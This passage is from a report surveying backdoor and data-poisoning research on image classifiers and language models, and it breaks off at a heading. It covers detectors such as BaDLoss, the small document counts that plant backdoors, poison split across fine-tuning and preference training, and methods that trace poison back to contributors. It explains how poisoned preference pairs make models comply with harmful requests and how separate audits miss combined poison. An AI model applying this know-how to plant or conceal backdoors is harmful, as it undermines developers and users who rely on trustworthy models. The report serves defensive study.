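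Spectral Signatures uses the same activations but finds the direction in which they vary most and removes the 15% of pictures furthest along it. The method relies on poisoned pictures being extreme in that direction. When several attacks share a label, one attack may determine the direction while pictures from the others look ordinary along it. The fixed quota can also be too small. If two attacks each added 500 pictures to a class of about 5,000, the method would remove roughly 900 pictures, fewer than the 1,000 poisoned ones.

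Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the speed of learning to identify poisoned pictures. A planted association is often easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog, so the loss, a measure of the model's error on a picture, may drop unusually fast for poisoned pictures. The method marks the pictures with the lowest loss after a few epochs and then trains the model to unlearn them. If several attacks are present, all the marked pictures can come from the easiest one, so the method misses poisoned pictures that the model learns more slowly. Alex and colleagues found the unlearning step unstable, so they removed the 15% of pictures with the lowest loss and retrained the model instead.

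The next table shows the average attack success rates in their tests. The last row is for BaDLoss, the detector they developed themselves.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | CIFAR-10, seven together | GTSRB, one attack at a time | GTSRB, six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation Clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
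| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Several of these methods were already weak against single attacks, so the presence of other attacks explains only part of their failure. Anti-Backdoor Learning even did better on CIFAR-10 when all seven attacks were present. The additional attacks most clearly weakened Spectral Signatures. It cut the success rate of one attack, which used a faint overlay pattern, to 2% when that attack was alone, but the rate was 99.8% when the other six were present.

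Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in four detectors that judge whether a model contains a backdoor. The detectors did well when all ten triggers had the same target. With shifted labels or random targets, their AUROC fell by nearly 50% and 40%, respectively. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. None of the detectors could identify the target labels in these cases.

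They also tried five methods of repairing a model using 500 trusted pictures. When the triggers shared a target, pruning suspicious neurons cut their average success rate from 98% to 10%, although one trigger still worked 43% of the time. When the targets were random, the average was still 79% after pruning. In later preliminary tests, Li and colleagues combined one stage to expose the backdoor with another to remove it, and reduced success rates to 3% or less.

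### BaDLoss, step by step

Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss to catch poisoned pictures whether the model learns them unusually quickly or unusually slowly. The defender needs 250 pictures known to be clean, which stay in the training set as a reference. The defender trains a model for 30 epochs and records the loss on every picture after each epoch. Several simultaneous attacks can make training unstable, so the defender leaves out epochs in which the average loss suddenly jumps. The remaining losses, up to 30 for each picture, form that picture's trajectory.

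BaDLoss then measures how far each picture's trajectory lies from the 50 nearest trajectories of trusted pictures. As a shortened example, suppose a trusted picture has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs. An ordinary picture with losses of 1.9, 1.3 and 0.5 is only 0.17 away. A poisoned picture that the model learns at once, with losses of 1.0, 0.1 and 0, is 1.6 away. One that it learns slowly, with losses of 2.3, 2.2 and 2.0, is 1.7 away. BaDLoss gives both poisoned pictures a high score, while Anti-Backdoor Learning would find only the one learned quickly.

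Finally, the defender removes the 40% of pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. This lowered the average attack success rate to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on GTSRB. In the preprint, Alex and colleagues compared these figures with averages of 64.48% and 84.28% for other defences, but those averages include the undefended model. Without it, they would be 61.7% and 83.5%. The 2025 version covers eight other defences, which average 63.44% and 74.83%. One of them had a lower attack success rate than BaDLoss on GTSRB, at 9.7%, but it reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary signs from 97% to 72%.

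The CIFAR-10 figure for BaDLoss is also somewhat uncertain. Another table in the 2025 version gives 11.35% for the same settings, mainly because one of the seven attacks succeeds 30% of the time in that table instead of 6%.

BaDLoss lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 94.8% on GTSRB. It also removed 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 pictures, though only about 4,000 were poisoned. At least four out of five removed pictures were therefore clean, so a BaDLoss flag would be very weak evidence against whoever supplied a picture. At the same rate, BaDLoss would flag almost 3.9 billion of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web corpus.

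On GTSRB, Alex and colleagues found that BaDLoss rejected 95% of the poisoned pictures, but also 53% of the clean pictures in the rarest classes and 26% of those in the most common. An analyst using BaDLoss to look for poisoners would wrongly accuse people who contributed rare data about twice as often as those who contributed common data.

Alex and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how often the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at different thresholds. With 20% of the data removed, the attacks still succeeded 60% of the time, and with 30% removed, 33%. A real defender can't choose a threshold this way, because measuring these rates requires knowing the triggers. Alex and colleagues suggest that the defender instead decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose and remove data up to that limit.

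The paper lists other limits. BaDLoss can miss poisoned pictures that the model happens to learn at a normal pace. It also works less well on small datasets. On Imagenette, which has about 9,500 training pictures, attacks still succeeded 19% of the time on average, and one succeeded 53% of the time. On the full ImageNet collection, with 1.2 million pictures, BaDLoss cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 16%, even though only 0.28% of the pictures were poisoned. The preprint predicts much poorer results in contrastive learning, where a model learns by comparing examples instead of from labels.

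### Detectors since 2024

Xiang and colleagues had already avoided the shifting median in 2022 by judging each class separately. For each picture, their method finds a small change that makes the model mislabel it, then tests whether the same change works on other pictures of the same class. In a clean model, such a change is usually specific to one picture, but in a backdoored model the search tends to find something close to the trigger, which works on nearly all pictures in the class.

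The test statistic is the expected share of other pictures on which a change works, called expected transferability or ET. For a pair of pictures, let M be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. Then

ET = 1/2 + (M − N)/2.

If M is 70% and N is 10%, ET is 80%. Xiang and colleagues flag a backdoor whenever ET exceeds 50%, regardless of the results for other classes, so having seven attacked classes doesn't make any one of them harder to detect. Alex and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it detects backdoors without removing them.

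Some later detectors catch models with several backdoors more easily than models with one. One is the method in *DeBackdoor* (2025), designed for defenders with little data. The paper argues that many triggers spread over many target classes leave a large footprint, and that a detector has to find only one of them to flag the model. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) supports this with CIFAR-10 results on Youden's J, the share of backdoored models caught minus the share of clean models wrongly flagged. Its best score was 0.86 for models with one backdoor and a perfect 1.00 for models with several. An older detector scored 0.14 on the models with several backdoors.

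*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, describing attacks with several triggers as more dangerous because they make detection and removal harder. The two views are compatible if one concerns detecting that something is wrong with a model and the other concerns repairing it. Each additional trigger gives a detector another chance to find a problem, but it also adds a backdoor that a repair method could miss.

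*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) gives an example of this second problem. Its method alters suspicious regions of a picture and checks whether the model's answer changes. With two triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, it cut the attack's success rate from 91.6% to 3.5%. But if a picture contains a strong trigger and a weak one, altering the weak one may not change the answer, because the strong one still produces the false label. The paper therefore warns against treating the result as a guarantee for other combinations.

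Detection accuracy also depends on which combination of triggers and targets researchers test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reported 98% detection accuracy on the ten triggers of Li and colleagues, compared with 90% for an older method. However, all ten triggers had the same target, the case Li and colleagues had found easiest for detectors.

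*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) studies poisoning with several targets at once in datasets of captioned pictures. It reports that its detector accurately found the poisoned pairs without knowing the targets, because the pictures and captions in those pairs still fitted together in unusual ways. Such datasets resemble web data more than CIFAR-10 does, but they are still far from the text corpora used to train language models, where researchers have also planted several backdoors at once.

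### From flagged pictures to parties

These methods flag a picture, a class or a whole model, but they don't show how many poisoners there were or who they were. In each of these experiments, the researchers planted all the triggers themselves, so no separate parties decided what to add. Li and colleagues avoid the term "multi-adversary attack" because one person can use ten triggers. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) defines its problem as a single adversary who plants all the triggers. Even parallel poisoning resembles the work of independent attackers only in that the poisoned pictures don't overlap.

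When Li and colleagues plotted the activations for their poisoned pictures, those with different triggers formed separate clusters if the targets were shared or random, but there were no meaningful clusters if the labels were shifted. An analyst might therefore be able to sort some poisoned pictures by trigger. However, Li and colleagues coloured the plots using their own records of which trigger was in which picture, and an outsider would have to find the clusters without those records.

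Another way to sort items is by the label they promote. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) does this for graph data, in which items are linked like accounts in a social network. Its method first finds suspicious items, then handles those for each target label as a separate group. In tests with several targets, 92.5% of the items it identified were poisoned, and it found 92.5% of all poisoned items.

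As with the clusters in list-decodable learning, neither kind of group reliably corresponds to one party, because one firm can plant two triggers and two firms can use the same one. The list of attacked classes from Xiang and colleagues' method has the same ambiguity.

One defence, proposed by Datta and colleagues, does use the identity of contributors. The defender keeps several models and chooses among them according to who is asking, so that contributors never get answers from a model trained on their own data. A trigger would then not work for the poisoner who planted it. But the defender has to know who supplied each picture and who is sending each query, and a poisoner could defeat the check with a second account.

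## Experiments on language models: how separate poisonings combine

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. By comparison, the image experiments in the previous section poisoned at least 0.2% of the training pictures. The same share of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would be about 19 million pages, five times what the Pravda network published in a year. Poison from different stages of a language model's training can also combine in ways that tests of each stage don't reveal.

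### About 250 documents at every size tested

Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed share of the training data. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, but some smaller models got half or double that. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

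The attack aimed to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

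The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the attack success rate (ASR) to

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

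### Why the number may not apply to beliefs

Training a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase is very different from training it to say that a dam is safe. In the theory of several groups, ordinary text doesn't counteract a trigger that never occurs in it, however small the poisoner's share. But every honest page about the dam competes with the planted claim that it is safe. If only ten honest pages mention the dam, 250 planted pages might change what the model says about it, but they might have no effect if a million do.

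Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested directly whether poisoning changes a model's beliefs. They planted text without a trigger that favoured one of two competing companies, such as one aircraft maker over another. The five models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They then checked whether each model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the chosen company than to the same statements with the names swapped. They found a clear shift towards the chosen company.

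Because the shares were fixed, the largest model received 20 times as much planted text as the smallest, but the effect was roughly the same in models of all sizes, especially at the higher shares. If only the number of planted documents mattered, the effect should have been stronger in the larger models. This suggests that beliefs depend on the share of planted text, but the evidence is weak because larger models may also differ in how they learn.

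The shift also faded when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

### Ten parties in a billion documents

Suppose ten parties each plant 250 documents in a corpus of a billion. Together they supply 2,500 documents, or 0.00025% of the corpus. Souly and colleagues planted only one backdoor in each model, so their experiments don't show whether all ten would work, though the image experiments suggest that different triggers can coexist.

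An auditor who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. To have a 50% chance of seeing a document from one particular party, the auditor would have to read about 2.8 million. Software can scan the whole corpus, but false alarms become a problem. Suppose a detector caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged one honest document in 1,000. It would flag about a million honest documents along with the 2,500 poisoned ones, so only one flagged document in 400 would be poisoned.

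Volume is also a poor guide to the number of parties, since one party with ten triggers could supply the same 2,500 documents.

Testing the model's general quality is no more help in detecting a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with its clean original on eight standard tests, the scores differed by at most one percentage point.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the harm that poisoning does to a model's predictions of clean text. They found that the fractional increase in perplexity is roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model's size and the length of its training. They prove that a should be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, possibly because rare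 examples carry much of the information in language.

These tests used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies, so the formula may not hold when only one document in 400,000 is poisoned. But under any formula of this kind, the general damage shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows, whereas the backdoors tested by Souly and colleagues did not weaken.

### Three triggers in one fine-tuning set

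Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted three triggers in the same data and compared the result with planting each one alone. They fine-tuned three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples of tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each trigger appeared in 150 examples with false labels, or 3% of the fine-tuning set, for a total of 9%.

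Every trigger worked at least 88% of the time. Adding the other two changed a trigger's success rate by less than two percentage points in every model. For comparison, a phrase nobody had planted produced the poisoner's chosen label about 20% of the time through ordinary mistakes.

The paper describes a single target label, so the experiment doesn't cover competition between poisoners. One team planted all three triggers, as in the image experiments.

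Triggers with similar wording did affect one another. In one model trained with a single trigger, the trigger's first word worked on its own 43% of the time. This rose to 71% when the training data also included other triggers made of similar words. A language model, like the image classifiers, can therefore respond to triggers that nobody planted.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also tried to repair a poisoned model. They compared its parameters with those of a clean model and found the largest changes in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They then reset selected layers to their original values and retrained them on clean data.

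| Layers retrained | Share of parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Embedding layer | 12.3% | 86.6% |
| All feed-forward layers | 65.8% | 26.8% |
| Embedding and feed-forward layers | 78.1% | 23.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |

Retraining the embedding and feed-forward layers removed nearly all of the backdoor, given that mistakes alone account for about 20%. However, the clean data used for retraining was the original training set with the poisoned examples removed. A developer who had such a set would already have found the poison, and could retrain the whole model with only slightly more effort.

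### Poison at two stages of training

Different outsiders may supply the data for different stages of training. Sanderson and colleagues studied poison in supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and in the preference training that follows. They used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The poison was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

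Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs of better and worse answers to adjust the model itself. For each pair, it tries to increase

log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's current probabilities for the better and worse answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities before preference training began. The model therefore becomes more likely to give the better answer relative to the worse one.

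Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the pairs less directly. The developers first train a separate reward model on them to score answers. The main model then writes its own answers and learns to produce ones that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

For both methods, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned pairs by adding the trigger to the prompt and swapping the better and worse answers. They gave the poisoning rate as a share of all preference pairs. For supervised fine-tuning, they gave it as a share of only the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, out of 24,500 in total. A 2% rate in fine-tuning means 90 poisoned examples, or 0.37% of the full set.

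### The single-attacker illusion

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples produced an attack success rate above 90% after supervised fine-tuning. But after clean DPO or clean PPO, the rate was near zero. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that this poison was harmless.

The backdoor returned if the preference data was also poisoned. An attack on one stage can look negligible by itself but do serious harm when combined with another attack, which Sanderson and colleagues call the single-attacker illusion. In these tests, a single adversary used the same trigger at both stages.

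With DPO, poison at each stage added to the effect of the other. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen3 model.

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The word "illusion" only partly fits DPO, because poisoning 1.5% of the pairs was dangerous on its own. Sanderson and colleagues also conclude that splitting 1.5% poisoning between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. But this total adds percentages of two different datasets, so the comparison doesn't show that the two strategies use the same number of poisoned items. Half a percent of the refusal examples is only about 22 examples.

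With PPO, poisoning only the supervised fine-tuning data achieved little, and poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. Combining the two attacks largely succeeded, and Sanderson and colleagues call them complementary.

This may be because PPO can reward only answers that the model being trained writes. If that model always refuses, a poisoned reward model has no harmful answers to reward. Poisoned fine-tuning examples can teach the model to write some. DPO doesn't have this limitation because the poisoned preference pairs already contain harmful answers.

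The PPO attack failed on the smallest Qwen3 model even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. However, a caption in the paper attributes some of the successful PPO results to the same model, so it is unclear which model produced them.

Sanderson and colleagues also tried all three stages in sequence: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO. Clean DPO data suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning so well that poisoned PPO data couldn't restore it. Poison introduced at the DPO stage survived into PPO. The researchers left out GRPO, a newer method that typically scores answers with fixed rules, because it gives outsiders no preference labels to falsify.

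### Separate adversaries with different triggers

A separate experiment on the Llama model simulated two adversaries who didn't know about each other and used different triggers. One poisoned 1% of the refusal examples, and the other poisoned 1% of the DPO pairs or 3% of the PPO pairs. Sanderson and colleagues scored the model's answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers.

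With DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. When a prompt contained both triggers, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone, so the later poison dominated and the two did not reinforce each other. With PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none.

The drop from 1.14 to 0.44 is small but unexpected, because clean DPO had removed the fine-tuning backdoor in the earlier tests. The second adversary's poison may have helped the first backdoor survive, even though the triggers were different. But the two sets of tests used different poisoning rates, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

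The strong combined effects thus came from a single adversary acting twice. The experiment with two adversaries shows that both can leave traces in one model, but it does not show independent parties producing a strong backdoor together.

### How well backdoors survive later training

The single-attacker illusion requires clean training to make the first backdoor inactive. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the behaviour they had planted. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in one model and below 30% in another. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic training to turn a model into an assistant.

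Two later studies found more persistent backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1% of their pretraining data. One way of writing the poison produced backdoors that survived clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while another produced a much weaker backdoor. The poisoning rate was over 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the study doesn't show that a backdoor planted with so few documents would survive.

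*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examined agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. Harmless fine-tuning lowered an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were higher, at 44% and 55%.

These results may differ because the clean data trained the models to do different things. The preference data used by Sanderson and colleagues rewarded harmless answers, which opposed the planted behaviour. Training on unrelated tasks may leave a backdoor partly intact because nothing in the data contradicts it. No study has varied this factor alone across these settings, and all the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rigorous test would require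 training a leading model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars per run.

### What separate audits miss

Suppose North supplies example answers and South supplies preference pairs, and both sets contain poisoned items with the same trigger. A developer who uses PPO might audit each supplier separately by training a test model on that supplier's data and trusted data for the other stage. Both test models would refuse harmful requests, so both suppliers would pass. A model trained on the two suppliers' data together could still comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger.

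Testing suppliers in pairs, one from each stage, would avoid this mistake but require many more tests. With 20 suppliers at each stage, a developer would need 40 tests to check them one at a time and 400 to check every pair. The developer could instead train one model on all the suppliers' data, but would then have to find the trigger without knowing which data to suspect.

The combined effect also makes it hard to divide responsibility. Removing either North's or South's data would disable the backdoor, so a method that removes one supplier at a time would attribute the whole effect to each of them.

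The combined effect also does not show that the firms planned it together. North and South may have agreed on the trigger, received it separately from the same client, or copied it from the same published example. The shared trigger is a better lead than the strength of the backdoor, since two firms are unlikely to choose the same unusual phrase by chance. But it suggests only that the phrase came from a common source.

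### Looking for poison in the text itself

Ordinary data filters already remove some planted text. To measure how much, Graf and colleagues inserted comments into saved copies of web pages, without posting anything on live websites, and ran the pages through steps used to build Olmo 3's training data. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the later filters, so about 4% of the inserted comments remained at the end.

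The filters did not seem to target poisoned pages. Pages with genuine comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for poisoned pages. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference either, probably because it compared whole pages, and the same comment can appear below many different articles.

Because of these losses, an investigator can find more planted comments in the raw archive than in the finished corpus. If 4% of them reach the corpus, the archive holds about 25 for each one that does. The discarded pages may also retain usernames, dates and links that help show which comments belong together.

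Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of rewriting the text with language models before training. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and similar poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies.

Searching for triggers is difficult too. A phrase that appears in 250 documents out of a billion could be a trigger, but it could also be the name of a village or a discontinued product. The detector would have to check whether something unusual regularly follows the phrase. This is easier if the poison is gibberish than if it is a fluent false claim, but strange text is common on the web.

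*ToxScreen* (2026) instead tests the finished model. Such tests may have to find the trigger almost exactly, because phrases similar to the trigger rarely activated Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor once the model had trained further on clean data.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) examines only the documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Its method, TRACE, calculates how strongly each token influences the answer. If the same influential tokens recur in several documents, TRACE flags the collection as poisoned and can also reveal the answer the poisoner wanted.

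To use this approach on pretraining data, an analyst would first have to select a small set of documents on one subject, such as the dam. TRACE might then reveal a shared message, but not whether it came from one firm, two firms, or honest reprints of an agency report.

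## Traceback experiments: from a bad output to the contributor

Separate audits of each supplier can miss poison that works only in combination. In traceback, the developer starts with a bad output that someone has noticed and works backwards to the training items or contributors that caused it.

### Measuring influence

The influence of a training item is the difference it made to one output. The most direct way to measure it is to remove the item, retrain the model and see how the output changes. This leave-one-out test takes too much computation to repeat for every item, since CIFAR-10 alone would require 50,000 training runs. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reviews several estimates that need less computation.

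Most traceback experiments use gradients. The gradient of a training item's loss describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. Training on the item moves the parameters in a direction that lowers its loss. If that movement also makes the bad output more likely, the item has pushed the model towards that output. To measure this, the investigator calculates the loss on the bad output as if it were the correct answer.

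One estimator, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. In simplified form, the influence of an item is the sum, over the checkpoints, of

η × (g · b),

where η is the learning rate (the size of the training steps), g is the item's gradient and b is the gradient for the bad output. The dot product g · b is large if the gradients are long and point the same way.

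Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this formula underrates items the model has already learned well, because their gradients are short. Suppose b is (3, 4), a poisoned item's gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and an honest item's is (4, −1). The dot product with b is 2.5 for the poisoned item and 8 for the honest one, so the honest item looks about three times as influential. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients leaves only their direction, and the scores become 1 for the poisoned item and 0.39 for the honest one.

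This correction matters for backdoors because models often learn planted associations quickly. Hammoudeh and Lowd call their corrected estimator GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity, and report that it often found every malicious item without flagging a clean one. They also use it to look for an attack's targets. A targeted input tends to have more highly influential training items than an ordinary input, whose influences are mostly weak.

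Unlearning is another way to approximate the leave-one-out test. The investigator trains the finished model a little further to remove the influence of one contributor's data, then checks whether the bad output has disappeared.

### When two contributors hold the same poison

Removing one contributor at a time can fail completely if two of them supplied the same poison. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, prove this for an idealised learner. Suppose there are a clean datasets and b poisoned ones, all the same size. The learner minimises

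aC + bP,

where C is the model's loss on a clean dataset and P its loss on a poisoned one. If some model achieves the lowest possible C and the lowest possible P at once, the best models overall are exactly those that do both, whatever the values of a and b. Removing one of two poisoned datasets changes b from 2 to 1, which leaves the backdoor in place.

Backdoors can meet this condition because clean data seldom contains the trigger, so the model can learn both behaviours without conflict. If North and South contributed duplicate poison, neither would get any blame, whereas each would get all of it in the earlier case where they poisoned different stages.

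Gradient similarity avoids this problem. For a given model, an item's score depends only on its own gradient and the bad output's gradient, so a second copy elsewhere in the data does not change the score.

### One traceback, step by step

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for organisations such as hospitals that train a model together without showing each other their data. It traces a bad output to data owners instead of individual items, partly to protect privacy. Suppose ten firms supply pictures for the security camera described in the first section, and the camera labels a person with a small sticker as a "safe object". With the settings that Rose and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the traceback would run as follows:

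1. During training, the system saves 50 checkpoints. At each one, it calculates a gradient for every training picture, using only the network's last layer, and compresses it to 64 numbers.
2. After the mistake, the system calculates and compresses the gradient for the camera's picture with the label "safe object", again at each checkpoint.
3. It compares the direction of this gradient with that of every training picture, multiplies each similarity by the learning rate and adds up the results across checkpoints.
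4. For each firm, it averages the 32 highest scores.
5. It ranks the firms by this average and accuses those above a threshold. The threshold comes from ordinary mistakes by clean models and aims to accuse only 0.1% of innocent owners.

The fourth step averages only each firm's highest scores, so that a firm's clean pictures don't mask its poisoned ones. Suppose one firm's pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, while every picture from an honest firm scores 0.4. Averaged over all pictures, the first firm scores 0.34 and the honest firm 0.4, so the honest firm looks worse. Averaged over the two highest scores, the first firm gets 0.85 and the honest firm still gets 0.4.

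The best number of scores to average depends on the attack, and a real investigator would have to choose the number without knowing the attack. When four owners shared the poison for one backdoor, UTrace flagged nearly all of them if it averaged 32 scores but fewer than 40% if it averaged 64. For another attack, 256 worked best.

### Accuracy as the poison spreads

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets: two image collections, one set of film reviews and one of features extracted from Windows programs. In the main tests, one to four of ten data owners were malicious. The total amount of poison stayed the same, so each malicious owner held less of it when there were more of them.

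The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace flagged in the CIFAR-10 tests. BadNets is a simple backdoor with false labels, and the subpopulation attack mislabels a group of similar pictures. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent use slightly altered pictures with correct labels.

| Attack | One malicious owner | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
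| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 24.0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 26.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 18.8% | 1.4% | 0% |

UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the honest owners in these tests, but for three of the four attacks it missed most of the owners responsible when four of them contributed the poisoned data.

The rankings were much more reliable. Mean average precision is 1 if every malicious owner ranks above every honest one, and with four malicious owners it was between 0.90 and 1 for all four attacks. For Witches' Brew, the top-ranked owner was always malicious, even when UTrace accused nobody. An investigator who knew there were four culprits could therefore have accused the top four and been mostly right, but investigators usually have to find out how many culprits there are.

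One likely reason for the missed accusations is that each owner had fewer poisoned pictures to raise the average. The threshold may also have contributed, because Rose and colleagues standardise the scores before applying it. If that means comparing each owner with the others, several culprits can make each other's scores look normal, much as several attacked classes did for Neural Cleanse. For example, if one of ten owners scores 1 and the rest score 0, that owner is three standard deviations above the mean. If four of the ten score 1, each is only 1.2 standard deviations above it.

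Approximate unlearning did better on some attacks and worse on others. It flagged every malicious owner in the BadNets tests, but also up to 2.5% of the honest ones. On the subpopulation attack, its success rate fell from 92% with one malicious owner to 2% with four. It beat UTrace on Sleeper Agent for every number of malicious owners tested, but with four, it found only 9% of them.

Rose and colleagues also designed three attacks to mislead unlearning. With four malicious owners, unlearning identified at most 19% of them, while UTrace identified at least 78%. The gap was also wide for a backdoor based on writing style in the film reviews, where UTrace identified 81% of the malicious owners and unlearning identified 5%.

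With 20 owners instead of ten, UTrace's results changed in different directions. It found only 43% of the eight malicious owners in the BadNets test but 60% in the subpopulation test. Even 20 owners is a very small number, and the researchers gave all of them a similar mix of pictures.

### Clusters and honest specialists

Poison Forensics, an earlier method, works by elimination. As Rose and colleagues describe it, the investigator sorts training items into clusters by their gradients and makes the model approximately unlearn one cluster at a time. If the bad output remains, the investigator rules that cluster out, and continues until no more can be ruled out. Clustering may keep duplicate poison from different owners together, but if the copies end up in separate clusters, unlearning either cluster may leave the bad output unchanged.

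In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send a server only the resulting model updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adapts influence estimation to this setting. The server stores the updates from selected training rounds and estimates how far each participant's updates pushed the model towards the bad output.

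This measure can wrongly implicate honest participants who specialise in one label. If the false label is "cucumber", a participant with thousands of genuine cucumber pictures has also made that label more likely. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, using an unrelated input with the same label. An honest specialist should score highly on both, while a poisoner should score highly only on the bad output.

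Suppose a poisoner scores 8 on the bad output and 1 on the unrelated input, while an honest specialist scores 6 and 7. Both are suspects because their first scores are positive. The method divides the second score by the first, which gives 0.13 for the poisoner and 1.17 for the specialist. Their combined ratio is (1 + 7)/(8 + 6), or 0.57. The method accuses suspects whose ratio is at or below the combined one, so it accuses only the poisoner.

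Jia and colleagues prove that malicious and benign participants differ in this way, under assumptions they acknowledge may not hold in practice. They report accurate tracing on five datasets, in experiments with 100 participants. The default setting made 20 of them malicious.

However, the threshold could clear some poisoners when several groups are involved. If the only suspects are two malicious groups with ratios of 0.1 and 0.2, the combined ratio lies between them and the method clears the second group. The method would also flag at least one suspect when the bad output came from an ordinary mistake, so an investigator first has to establish that poisoning caused it. Jia and colleagues say their method can be adapted to check this.

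### Tracing insecure code to files

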